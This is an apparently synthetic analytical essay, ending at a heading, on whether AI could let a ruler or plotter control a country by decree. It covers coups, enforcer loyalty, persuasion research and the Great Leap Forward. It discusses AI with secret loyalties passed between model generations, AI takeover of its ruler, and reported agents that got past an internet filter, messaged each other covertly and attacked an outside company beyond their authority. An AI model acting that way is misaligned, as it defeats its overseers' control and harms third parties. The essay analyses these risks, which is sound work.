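# Could AI let someone control a whole country by decree?

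## What control by decree requires

Control by decree means changing how a population behaves by issuing an order and enforcing it, without first winning the population's agreement. Governments have tried to control harvests, births, gangs, infections and women's clothing this way. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the subject more important because cameras, language models and armed drones can now do some of the work that once required police officers, informants and soldiers. If machines did enough of that work, one person or a small group might be able to rule a country against the wishes of nearly everyone in it, including its police and soldiers.

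### Who would give the orders

The obvious candidate to rule by decree is a head of state, who already has legal authority, a police force and an army. A military command has the weapons but usually little experience of running a civilian administration. The leaders of an AI company have neither police nor legal authority, though they may control systems that everyone else relies on. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), raises the possibility that such companies could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. A foreign power might also try to subdue a rival state, but it would usually know less about the country than any domestic ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one country, company or even person ends up with almost all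 the power in the world.

"National scale" here means that an order binds most of a country's population, or everyone in a large group within it, such as women of childbearing age or an ethnic minority. "Decisive control" requires more than great power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because one also has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For a single country, then, control is decisive only if an order would stand even if opponents tried the courts, elections, strikes, mutiny and foreign help.

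### Detection, enforcement and the aim

An order to a whole population creates three jobs. Detection is finding out who is breaking the order. Enforcement is making people comply, by penalty, confinement or force. Achieving the aim is getting the result the ruler wanted from the order, which obedience does not guarantee. A speed limit is a simple example of how a ruler can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another.

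On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, which are mostly residential or busy pedestrian streets with streetlights, from 30mph to 20mph. The length of road with a 20mph limit rose from about 870km to 13,000km, according to Welsh Government statistics. This was not a dictator's decree, since the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) had voted for the change in 2022. But the limit was imposed without asking each driver to agree, and a petition against it drew a record number of signatures.

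Roadside teams with speed-measuring equipment have been detecting speeding since January 2024, and drivers face action from 26mph upwards. The BBC's *More than 100,000 speeding offences in 20mph zones* reports 112,699 offences up to March 2025. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers 38 sites on main through roads, where sensors recorded around 6 million vehicles during four weeks of summer 2025, 17.3% of them travelling at 30mph or more. There were therefore about a million clear breaches at 38 sites in four weeks, compared with some 113,000 offences recorded across Wales in a year and a half.

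*Superintelligence and Law* treats gaps in enforcement as normal, because officials have limited time and attention and so detect and punish only some breaches. AI agents with superhuman speed and scale could bring what the paper calls "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities discover and penalize even the most minor infraction. The paper's example is the policing of online conversation, which has been limited by the amount of reading it takes. Enforcing speed limits would hardly require such agents, since enough ordinary cameras would catch most speeding.

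Enforcement in Wales is easy by comparison, because a fine is usually enough and few drivers resist. Much of the compliance also seems to have come without enforcement. At the monitored sites, the share of vehicles travelling at or below 24mph, the official measure of compliance, rose from 22.6% before the change to 57.9% the following winter. Half of that winter's measurements date from November 2023, before the roadside teams had started work, so penalties cannot account for all of the early change. By summer 2025 the share had fallen to 51.5%. Five sites in Wrexham went back to 30mph that year, and the share there fell from 49.9% in July to 22.7% in September. Two weeks of data from five sites is thin evidence, but it suggests that many drivers had slowed down only because of the sign.

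The main aim of Wales's 20mph limit was to reduce injuries. Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026) gives provisional police figures of 378 casualties on those roads between April and June 2026, down from 584 in the same quarter of 2023. Casualties had already been falling for a decade, so comparing Wales with its neighbours is more informative. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) found that from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2024, casualties on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 23.8% in Wales and 5.2% in England, and rose by 3.1% in Scotland. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* (2026) still advises scepticism towards very confident claims about cause, and recommends comparing collision data from the three years before and after the change. The final evaluation is due in 2029.

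So about half of the drivers at the monitored sites were not complying, by the official measure, but the limit was probably achieving its aim anyway, because average speed there had fallen by 3.3mph. People can also do exactly what an order says and cause a disaster, which perfect detection of disobedience would not prevent. A camera on every Welsh street would raise compliance, but it would not show whether 20mph was the right limit.

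Wales's default 20mph speed limit is not decisive control either. Councils have restored 30mph on some roads, and the default survives because a majority in the Senedd supports it, so a different majority could end it. Groves reports in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* that a motion to abolish the default failed by 51 votes to 37.

### Why rulers depend on enforcers

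A ruler depends on his enforcers, the police, soldiers, officials and informants who carry out his orders. They can be lazy, steal or refuse to obey. He has to worry about this when he wants them to arrest or fire on thousands of demonstrators, which is much harder for a police officer to do than writing a speeding ticket.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (here the ruler) needs an agent (say, the chief of the secret police) to act for him. The agent has his own interests and knows things the ruler does not, such as how hard his officers work, how competent they are, and where the money goes.

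Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, turn this into a small mathematical model. The ruler gives the security service a budget B. Its chief spends an amount S on actual security and keeps the rest, B − S, for himself, and the ruler can neither see nor punish his choice. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is a number between 0 and 1 for the competence of the service, which only the chief knows. If the regime falls, the chief loses a fraction γ of what he took and keeps the remainder, perhaps in a bank account abroad. He therefore picks S to maximize what he can expect to keep:

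(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS)

The solution is

S* = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ), or zero where this is negative.

Even a chief who would lose everything if the regime fell (γ = 1) spends only half of the budget on security. If he spent all of it, he would have nothing left to protect. The share drops quickly as his prospects outside the regime improve. With a budget of 0.6 and a fully competent service (α = 1), a chief who would lose 80% of his takings spends about 29% of the budget on security, and one who would lose 60% spends nothing.

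The ruler sets the security budget with this in mind, so where corruption is worse, he spends more and gets less protection. A large budget can therefore be a sign of weakness. Dragu and Gieczewski give the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which by the 1980s was the largest in the world relative to population. In October 1989 its minister ordered mass arrests, and the local precincts ignored the order.

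A ruler's agents can do worse than steal or shirk. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach notes that dictators are in a peculiar position because their agents can try to replace them, through a palace or military coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* adds another kind of disloyalty, in which the army stages no coup but declines to put down an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save the ruler.

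Some rulers guard against betrayal by choosing less able subordinates. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and their Viziers* that an able deputy is dangerous because he is better at telling potential plotters apart, so weak rulers in particular prefer loyal but mediocre deputies. Threats of punishment have limited effect because a dictator can carry them out only if he survives the betrayal.

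AI could change this problem in two ways. It could help the ruler watch his agents, to see how much of the budget reaches security and who is failing to turn up. Or it could replace some of them with machines, which have no bank accounts abroad and no careers to protect under the next government. Agents who are watched may still refuse an order, and a ruler who replaces them would still need human agents to build, repair and command the machines.

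### Three positions

Some writers argue that AI removes the dependence on human enforcers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who builds an automated army and police force that follow orders "with total loyalty" and suppress uprisings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, develops a version of this argument. So does a report on AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters.

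Another view is that control by decree does not require AI, because united elites can already solve hard social problems. On this view, existing police forces and prisons are enough if the people who hold political, military and economic power agree on one goal, and disagreement among them is usually the reason a state seems incapable. El Salvador's crackdown on its gangs is the test case for this claim.

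Sceptics answer that AI does not remove the reasons decrees fail. Rulers order the wrong thing because they do not know local conditions or because nobody dares to tell them, and people who never agreed to an order look for ways round it. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, observe that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened, because censorship does not resolve grievances such as unpaid wages.

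*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A state cannot jail a program or sway it with threats and rewards, because it lacks the feelings these work on, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. The same technology would also put citizens out of work and give them a grievance. The point about punishment seems weaker than the one about unemployment, because a ruler does not need to frighten a machine that reliably obeys him. The argument therefore depends on how reliable the machines turn out to be.

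The three positions partly address different tasks, so a person could accept parts of each. The claim about loyal machines concerns enforcing orders. The sceptics' point about knowledge concerns deciding what to aim at, and it could hold even if a ruler's robots never disobeyed. Carrozza and colleagues say AI makes control faster, more extensive and more adaptable, but note that China's system still relies on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. They think the effect may be larger in countries that never built such a network and can now buy a partial substitute ready-made. Whether bought cameras can replace those committees depends on enforcement as much as detection, because cameras can't arrest the protesters they identify.

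### How to compare the cases

Each case that follows is assessed on four measures. The first is compliance, the share of people who did as the order required, so far as anyone could count them. The second is duration, which covers how long they kept complying and why they stopped. The third is the number of people killed or imprisoned, together with the number the state employed as enforcers. The number of enforcers deserves as much attention as the rest because it is the figure in this group that AI is most likely to reduce. The fourth is whether the order achieved its aim, whatever the level of compliance. Each case also covers which part of the work AI did or could have done.

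*Why Orwell would hate AI*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out that even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades before internal resistance, war or a succession struggle brings them down. A regime that lasts twenty years has therefore done well by historical standards, though it is still far from permanent.

The cases run from 1958 to 2026: China's Great Leap Forward, birth policy in Romania and China, the East German secret police, El Salvador's gang crackdown, China's pandemic controls, predictive policing in Xinjiang, dress codes in Iran, the drone war in Ukraine and the occupation of Iraq. In each, someone tried to impose their will on a large population or a rival state, and enough evidence survives to check what happened. Some relied almost entirely on human labour and others on cameras and software, so we can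 see what the technology added.

Cases chosen this way may not be representative. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) had a similar problem in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six AI systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They could include only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they warn that information on covert systems has gaps. Historical cases are also skewed because people remember the extreme ones. Nobody keeps a list of all the orders that governments have issued, including the dull ones that worked and the foolish ones that officials quietly dropped, so there is no way to calculate how often orders succeed.

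A handful of cases cannot give a probability. If four out of ten decrees had achieved their aims, the next would not necessarily have a 40% chance, especially if it were backed by machines that did not exist when most of the ten began. The numbers people do offer are personal judgements. The 80,000 Hours author puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at much less than 1% and mentions that others have given estimates as high as 5%. A case can show where an order broke down and whether the failure was in something a machine could have done better.

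## The argument that AI could replace the people who carry out orders

The idea that machines could free a ruler from relying on human enforcers is older than today's chatbots. Noah Smith, an American economics writer, drew it from military history in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014), an essay on his blog that the news site Quartz ran as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*.

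Smith writes that in 1400 horse archers, noblemen who had trained for war all their lives, dominated the battlefield. Guns ended that dominance, because a poor farmer with two weeks' practice could shoot an archer off his horse. From then on, winning wars required motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Smith argues that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support, and that their regimes became less horrible once people saw through them. If autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry, their owners could do what they liked to everyone else, whatever the public thought.

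Smith also worries that if robots did the work as well as the fighting, the rich would neither need nor fear the rest of the population. Smith notes that governments that live off natural resources instead of their citizens' work, such as those of Saudi Arabia and Russia, already put a lot of money and effort into preventing rebellion.

The essay conflates two limits on a ruler: the population might fight back, and his own soldiers might refuse to fire. Smith concedes that "People Power" also produced the tyrannies of the Soviet Union and Mao's China, so arming many people did not prevent tyranny. The argument that soldiers might refuse is stronger. Their refusal matters most during a coup, when every officer has to decide whom to obey.

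### How coups work without AI

The political scientist Naunihal Singh compiled all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), and interviewed officers who had been on either side of attempts in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh rejects older theories that treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Most of the officers told Singh that they looked for the side that was more likely to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that soldiers want above all to avoid a civil war.

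Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game. In such a game, each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, so his choice depends on what he thinks they will do, according to the definition quoted in Good Authority's review of the book.

A simplified version of one officer's choice shows why his opinions count for so little. Suppose he gains w if he backs the winner and loses l if he backs the loser, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Suppose also that he likes the government, so staying loyal is worth an extra v to him whatever happens. Joining the coup is better for him if

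pw − (1 − p)l > (1 − p)w − pl + v

which simplifies to

p > 1/2 + v/(2(w + l)).

An officer with no preference between the two sides joins as soon as he thinks the coup is more likely than not to win. An officer for whom v is a tenth of w + l joins once he thinks the coup has a 55% chance. If officers who back the losing side are executed, l is very large, so even a supporter of the government will join when he thinks the coup's chance is slightly above 50%.

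Plotters therefore try to raise p in every officer's mind. They usually do this by seizing the main radio or television station and announcing that they have already won. Singh thinks they should use their airtime to tell officers that the rest of the army has joined, rather than to explain why their cause is just.

Beliefs can also defeat the stronger side. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in 1991, they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

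Orbach thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and for some hours the army's leaders seemed divided. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rebellion. Officers who thought he was divine could no longer support the rebels, however good the rebels' chances had looked. In the formula, v had become larger than w + l, which pushes the required probability above 100%.

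Broadcasts have also lost some of their power. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh told WNYC Studios that a coup has to appear inevitable, and this one never did.

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that this is because plotters wait only until their chances justify the risk of being hanged. If that is right, a technology that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without changing the success rate much.

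### Loyal machines, secret loyalties and exclusive access

A coup plotter today needs his own troops to follow him and the rest of the army to decide not to stop him. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

A plotter with robot soldiers would not have to recruit his own troops. The robots could also influence the remaining human soldiers, because an officer who faced an army of drones would think the plotter was likely to succeed. AI would then only have to replace enough soldiers to convince the rest that resistance was hopeless.

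Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They say such systems would be far beyond those of 2025. They name three features of such AI that would make a coup easier, the first of which they call singular loyalty. Today soldiers, civil servants and workers hold some power because a ruler needs them. A workforce of machines could obey one person and do the jobs of any human workers who went on strike against him.

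Singular loyalty can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state who faces a dangerous rival wants robot soldiers quickly and insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some circumstances the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, and the head of state could use them to overthrow the constitution even though no engineer built them for that purpose.

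However, a plotter might not know that a military's AI would obey him. Davidson and colleagues think militaries are more likely to use AI that nobody trained with a coup in mind, so its behaviour during a coup would be hard to predict. The plotter would have to test software instead of sounding out colonels. That might be safer, since a colonel can report the conversation. Robots that run the same model would also probably respond in similar ways. But a test might not show what they would do in a coup, because AI models are known to behave differently in different circumstances and he could not rehearse a coup in the capital.

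Secret loyalties are harder to notice. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the army or the government while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. He could have AI systems do all the technical work, so no employee would need to know. Each generation of AI would build the next and pass the loyalty on, until the army bought a system that had it.

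Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions. When Davidson and colleagues published their report in 2025, this deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it in a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. The danger they describe depends on AI taking over AI research, which would remove the human researchers who might notice the deception.

The last of the three risk factors is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the best AI for themselves. The report gives a rough calculation of how large a workforce they might command. By 2030 the largest AI company could have the equivalent of 10⁸ of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company might use 40% of that capacity:

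10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²³ operations a second.

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain, dividing the computation available to AI by these estimates would give between one million and ten billion human-equivalent workers. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, and it depends entirely on the assumption about efficiency. The calculation also covers only mental work, and a ruler would need robots to replace people in physical tasks such as clearing a public square. Davidson and colleagues quote a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 if factories made them in large numbers. They add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

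### Amodei's four tools

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei applies the argument more to governments than to plotters. He argues that existing autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have those limits.

Amodei assumes "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. He lists four tools that such AI would give a ruler.

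Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each attack, are the most direct way AI could replace the people who carry out orders. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He described the drones then used in the Russia-Ukraine war as not yet fully autonomous and a tiny fraction of what might be possible.

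Surveillance is further along, as China already uses AI to watch its population, including the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Amodei thinks powerful AI might read all the world's electronic communications and produce a complete list of people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. No government has such a list, and compiling even a partial one used to take many informants.

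A reliable list might also protect a ruler from his own officers. In Capozza's model, terror protects a regime if it is selective but topples it if it is indiscriminate. A loyal general has no reason to attempt a coup if the secret police arrest only real plotters. But if the software often accuses loyal generals, they have good reason to overthrow the ruler before they are arrested, so the same tool could make him less safe.

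Amodei describes how a personal AI agent could spread propaganda by getting to know someone over years and using what it learns to shape their opinions. He thinks this could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. As present-day evidence he offers "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends", which show that chatbots can strongly affect some users, but not that a government could choose what those users believe.

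The last item on Amodei's list is strategic advice. He compares it to having a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor. Such an AI could plan how to use the other tools and invent new ones. This is the hardest of his claims to test, because testing a strategy requires opponents who respond to it.

Surveillance would detect people who break an order, weapons would enforce it, and successful propaganda would reduce the number of people who disobey. Of these tools, only the advice could help a ruler choose an order that achieves its aim, and only if the advice was good and he listened to it.

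### How far persuasion goes

Propaganda is easier to test than the other tools because researchers can have volunteers talk to a chatbot and measure how their views change. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a comparison group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

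The AI did better than all the human persuaders, who ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
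| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart, which would help a government spread propaganda.

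The AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average by about 7p.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers found no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on a new decision to give.

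A single successful conversation therefore doesn't give a ruler control. To keep the 12.9-point effect, the ruler would have to keep talking to people, and they would have to keep reading. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policy questions, and someone whose brother is in prison may be less willing to chat with the government for 14 minutes. Amodei's stronger claim is about years of conversation with a single AI, which the experiments did not cover, so it remains untested. People may also disobey a policy they agree with. A farmer who has come to agree with a grain quota may still hide grain when his family is hungry.

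Germany between the wars offers a test on the scale of a country. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses two sudden changes in what the radio broadcast. In 1929 the Weimar government, which had kept politics off the air, introduced pro-government political news and gave the Nazis no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the radio switched to Nazi propaganda. Adena and colleagues estimated the signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters, to compare how the vote changed in places with and without radio.

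Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. They estimate that radio had the opposite effect in the March 1933 election, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, raising the party's share from 41.0% to 43.9%. They call this effect modest but important. It accounts for about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the previous November, so most of the gain had other causes. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings.

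Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them find Jews to deport. Most deportations of Jews to concentration camps before 1942 followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and exposure to Nazi radio increased both deportations and the number of antisemitic letters that people sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

But radio worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly from pogroms in 1348–50, during the Black Death. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, there were fewer deportations and fewer letters where people could hear the broadcasts. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who disbelieved the propaganda learned about the regime from it and may have become more willing to resist, for instance by hiding Jews. A personal AI agent could avoid some of this by telling each listener something different,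 but it would still be speaking for the government, and the government's strongest opponents would have the most reason to distrust it.

Brief persuasion can still be enough if it comes at the right moment. Later in March 1933 the Nazis and their allies passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government issue decrees without consulting parliament. By the summer they had banned every other party, so voters who changed their minds in the autumn had nobody else to vote for. In a coup, the time needed is even shorter. An officer has to believe for only a day or so that the plotters are winning, and a large number of false claims, delivered quickly, might well persuade him.

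### Rivals, disobedient machines and unwilling developers

One objection is that a ruler's opponents will also have AI, which they could use to uncover plots, defend computer networks and answer propaganda. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. But they doubt that everyone will, because the cost of training the best models is rising and the leading company might pull far ahead once AI can do AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would then compress three years of progress into four months. In that case, a company four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

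That 40% is one researcher's judgement, and the report also mentions a trend in the other direction. In one dataset of the most expensive AI models, four groups built all the models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups have built such models since.

Amodei has a better answer, which does not depend on one company or country getting ahead. Even if several governments had equally powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own citizens, who would have nothing comparable. The rivals that matter are therefore inside the country: courts, opposition parties, newspapers and separate branches of the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

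The historian Yuval Noah Harari has raised a different problem, that AI could gain control over the ruler it serves. A dictator who gets all his reports from one AI system would be easy to steer, because the system would control what he knows. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a similar possibility, in which someone seizes power with AI that only pretends to obey him and rules until the AI takes over. This risk might make a cautious ruler hesitate, but it would not help his subjects, who would have lost control of their government whether he or the AI ruled.

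A more immediate difficulty is that AI agents in 2026 do not reliably stay within their authority. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

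In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

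A general would not want 1,200 soldiers who set up a secret message board and attacked a target of their own choosing. The argument about loyal machines assumes that somebody has learned to prevent such behavior and can make an army obey one man perfectly. Yet Amodei himself writes elsewhere in his essay that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that training them is more an art than a science.

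But disobedient AI agents can't be relied on to protect people the way soldiers do when they refuse to fire on a crowd. The agents at Hugging Face went beyond their instructions and did harm that nobody had asked for. A ruler also doesn't need perfect machines, since his human enforcers steal, shirk and sometimes change sides. He might accept an unreliable system for reading messages long before he trusted one with weapons.

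Developers could also refuse to supply the tools. Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that democracies should not cross. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice under strict safeguards, because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear about the weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" could let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department got into a dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

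A company that refuses is in much the same position as an officer who refuses during a coup. Its refusal stops the ruler if the other companies refuse too, but makes little difference if a competitor takes the contract. Amodei also notes that governments without their own leading AI companies could seize the data centres on their territory and run existing models there.

Engineers inside a company can also check its leaders by objecting, resigning or talking to journalists. Davidson and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI takes over the engineers' work, which could leave a few executives in charge of everything. Some of those executives might want power for themselves, and Amodei includes AI companies in his own list of possible threats, though he calls this somewhat awkward. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, have independent groups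 test them, and build security that even senior executives can't bypass. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power.

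## China's Great Leap Forward: orders obeyed on false information

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output very quickly. Local officials mostly did what he wanted, and often more, and the result was the deadliest famine in history. This counts against the view that a ruler's main problem is disloyal enforcers.

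### What the party ordered

The party merged village farms into people's communes, large collectives that owned the land and directed the work. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how the state banned private stores of grain and kept peasants from moving away. Communal kitchens replaced family cooking, so people ate what their collective gave them. After each harvest the communes had to hand over a quota of grain, which fed the cities, paid for foreign machinery and went into reserves.

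Mao also wanted to double steel output in 1958. Villagers built small "backyard" furnaces and melted down pots and tools in them. Much of the metal was useless, and the work took labour away from the fields.

Most people obeyed. By the eve of the famine almost all workers were eating in communal dining halls, and the state's grain collection rose by 40% between 1957 and 1959 while output fell by 13%. Some peasants illegally hid grain or ate unripe crops from the fields. The government began to retreat in the summer of 1960, when many of the victims were already dead, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. The campaign lasted about three years and failed to raise farm output, with grain production per person falling by about 15% in 1959 alone.

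Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million (Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Dikötter, 2010), with 30 million (Banister, 1987) in between. They differ partly because researchers have to judge how many deaths went unrecorded and how many people would have died anyway. Thirty million deaths would be about one in twenty of the population. Most victims lived in the countryside, and young children and the elderly died at the highest rates.

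### How obedience produced a famine

Local officials competed to report miraculous harvests, which they called "satellites". According to earlier research cited in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), reports overstated the national grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959.

Suppose a county harvests 200 tonnes of grain, reports 400 and owes the state 30% of what it reports. It hands over 120 tonnes and keeps 80. If it had reported honestly, it would have handed over 60 and kept 140. In general, a county that harvests H, reports k times as much and owes a share q of its report keeps

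H(1 − qk).

If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, a county that reports accurately keeps 70% of its grain. A county that exaggerates as much as the country did in 1958 keeps 44%, and one that reports three and a third times its real harvest owes all of it.

The actual terms could be worse than a flat 30%. The central government told officials to collect 80 to 90% of any surplus, so overreporting a harvest by 200 tonnes could add 160 to 180 tonnes to what a county owed. When the grain wasn't there, officials accused farmers of hiding it, ransacked homes, interrogated heads of households and withheld rations.

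But exaggeration and heavy quotas can't explain the whole famine, because the countryside as a whole still had enough food. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories per day. They put the amount needed to prevent deaths at 804, averaged over all ages. That seems very low, but the food supply also exceeded the 1,871 calories they allow for heavy work and healthy child development. Millions could starve only if the food was very unevenly distributed.

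To find out which places lacked food, Meng and colleagues compared death rates and grain production in 19 provinces, which held 77% of the population. They didn't trust official harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated production from the weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties, since a severe famine leaves few survivors among people born just before or during it. In normal years, a province's grain production had no clear link to its death rate. During the famine, places that produced more food per person had more deaths.

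Meng and colleagues attribute this to the government setting quotas in advance and taking a larger share from more productive regions. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the government based its quotas on production from at least two years earlier. The researchers illustrate this with two farming regions and a city that each need 100 tonnes of food to survive. The government sets its quotas to give all three the same amount on average, knowing that one harvest in five will be bad.

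| Tonnes of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Taken (−) or supplied (+) by the state | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A grows the most food but is the only region where people starve. Nobody has lied, and the bad harvest still totals 336 tonnes, so each region would get 112 tonnes if the state adjusted its quotas.

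To test this on real provinces, Meng and colleagues estimated the harvest that the government would have expected in year t:

expected harvest = (1 + g)² × harvest in year t − 2,

where g is the province's average growth rate over the three most recent years for which the government had figures. The bigger the gap between the expected and the actual harvest, the more people died. They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, and they call the calculation crude.

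This account differs from the example of the lying county, where the quota depends on the latest report. False reports could still have raised later quotas if the government's checks failed to correct them. Meng and colleagues also suggest that fixed quotas were partly a defence against lying, because an official gains less from a false report if it doesn't change his quota. If so, the government couldn't respond to a bad harvest partly because it couldn't trust the officials who reported harvests.

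### Why officials exaggerated

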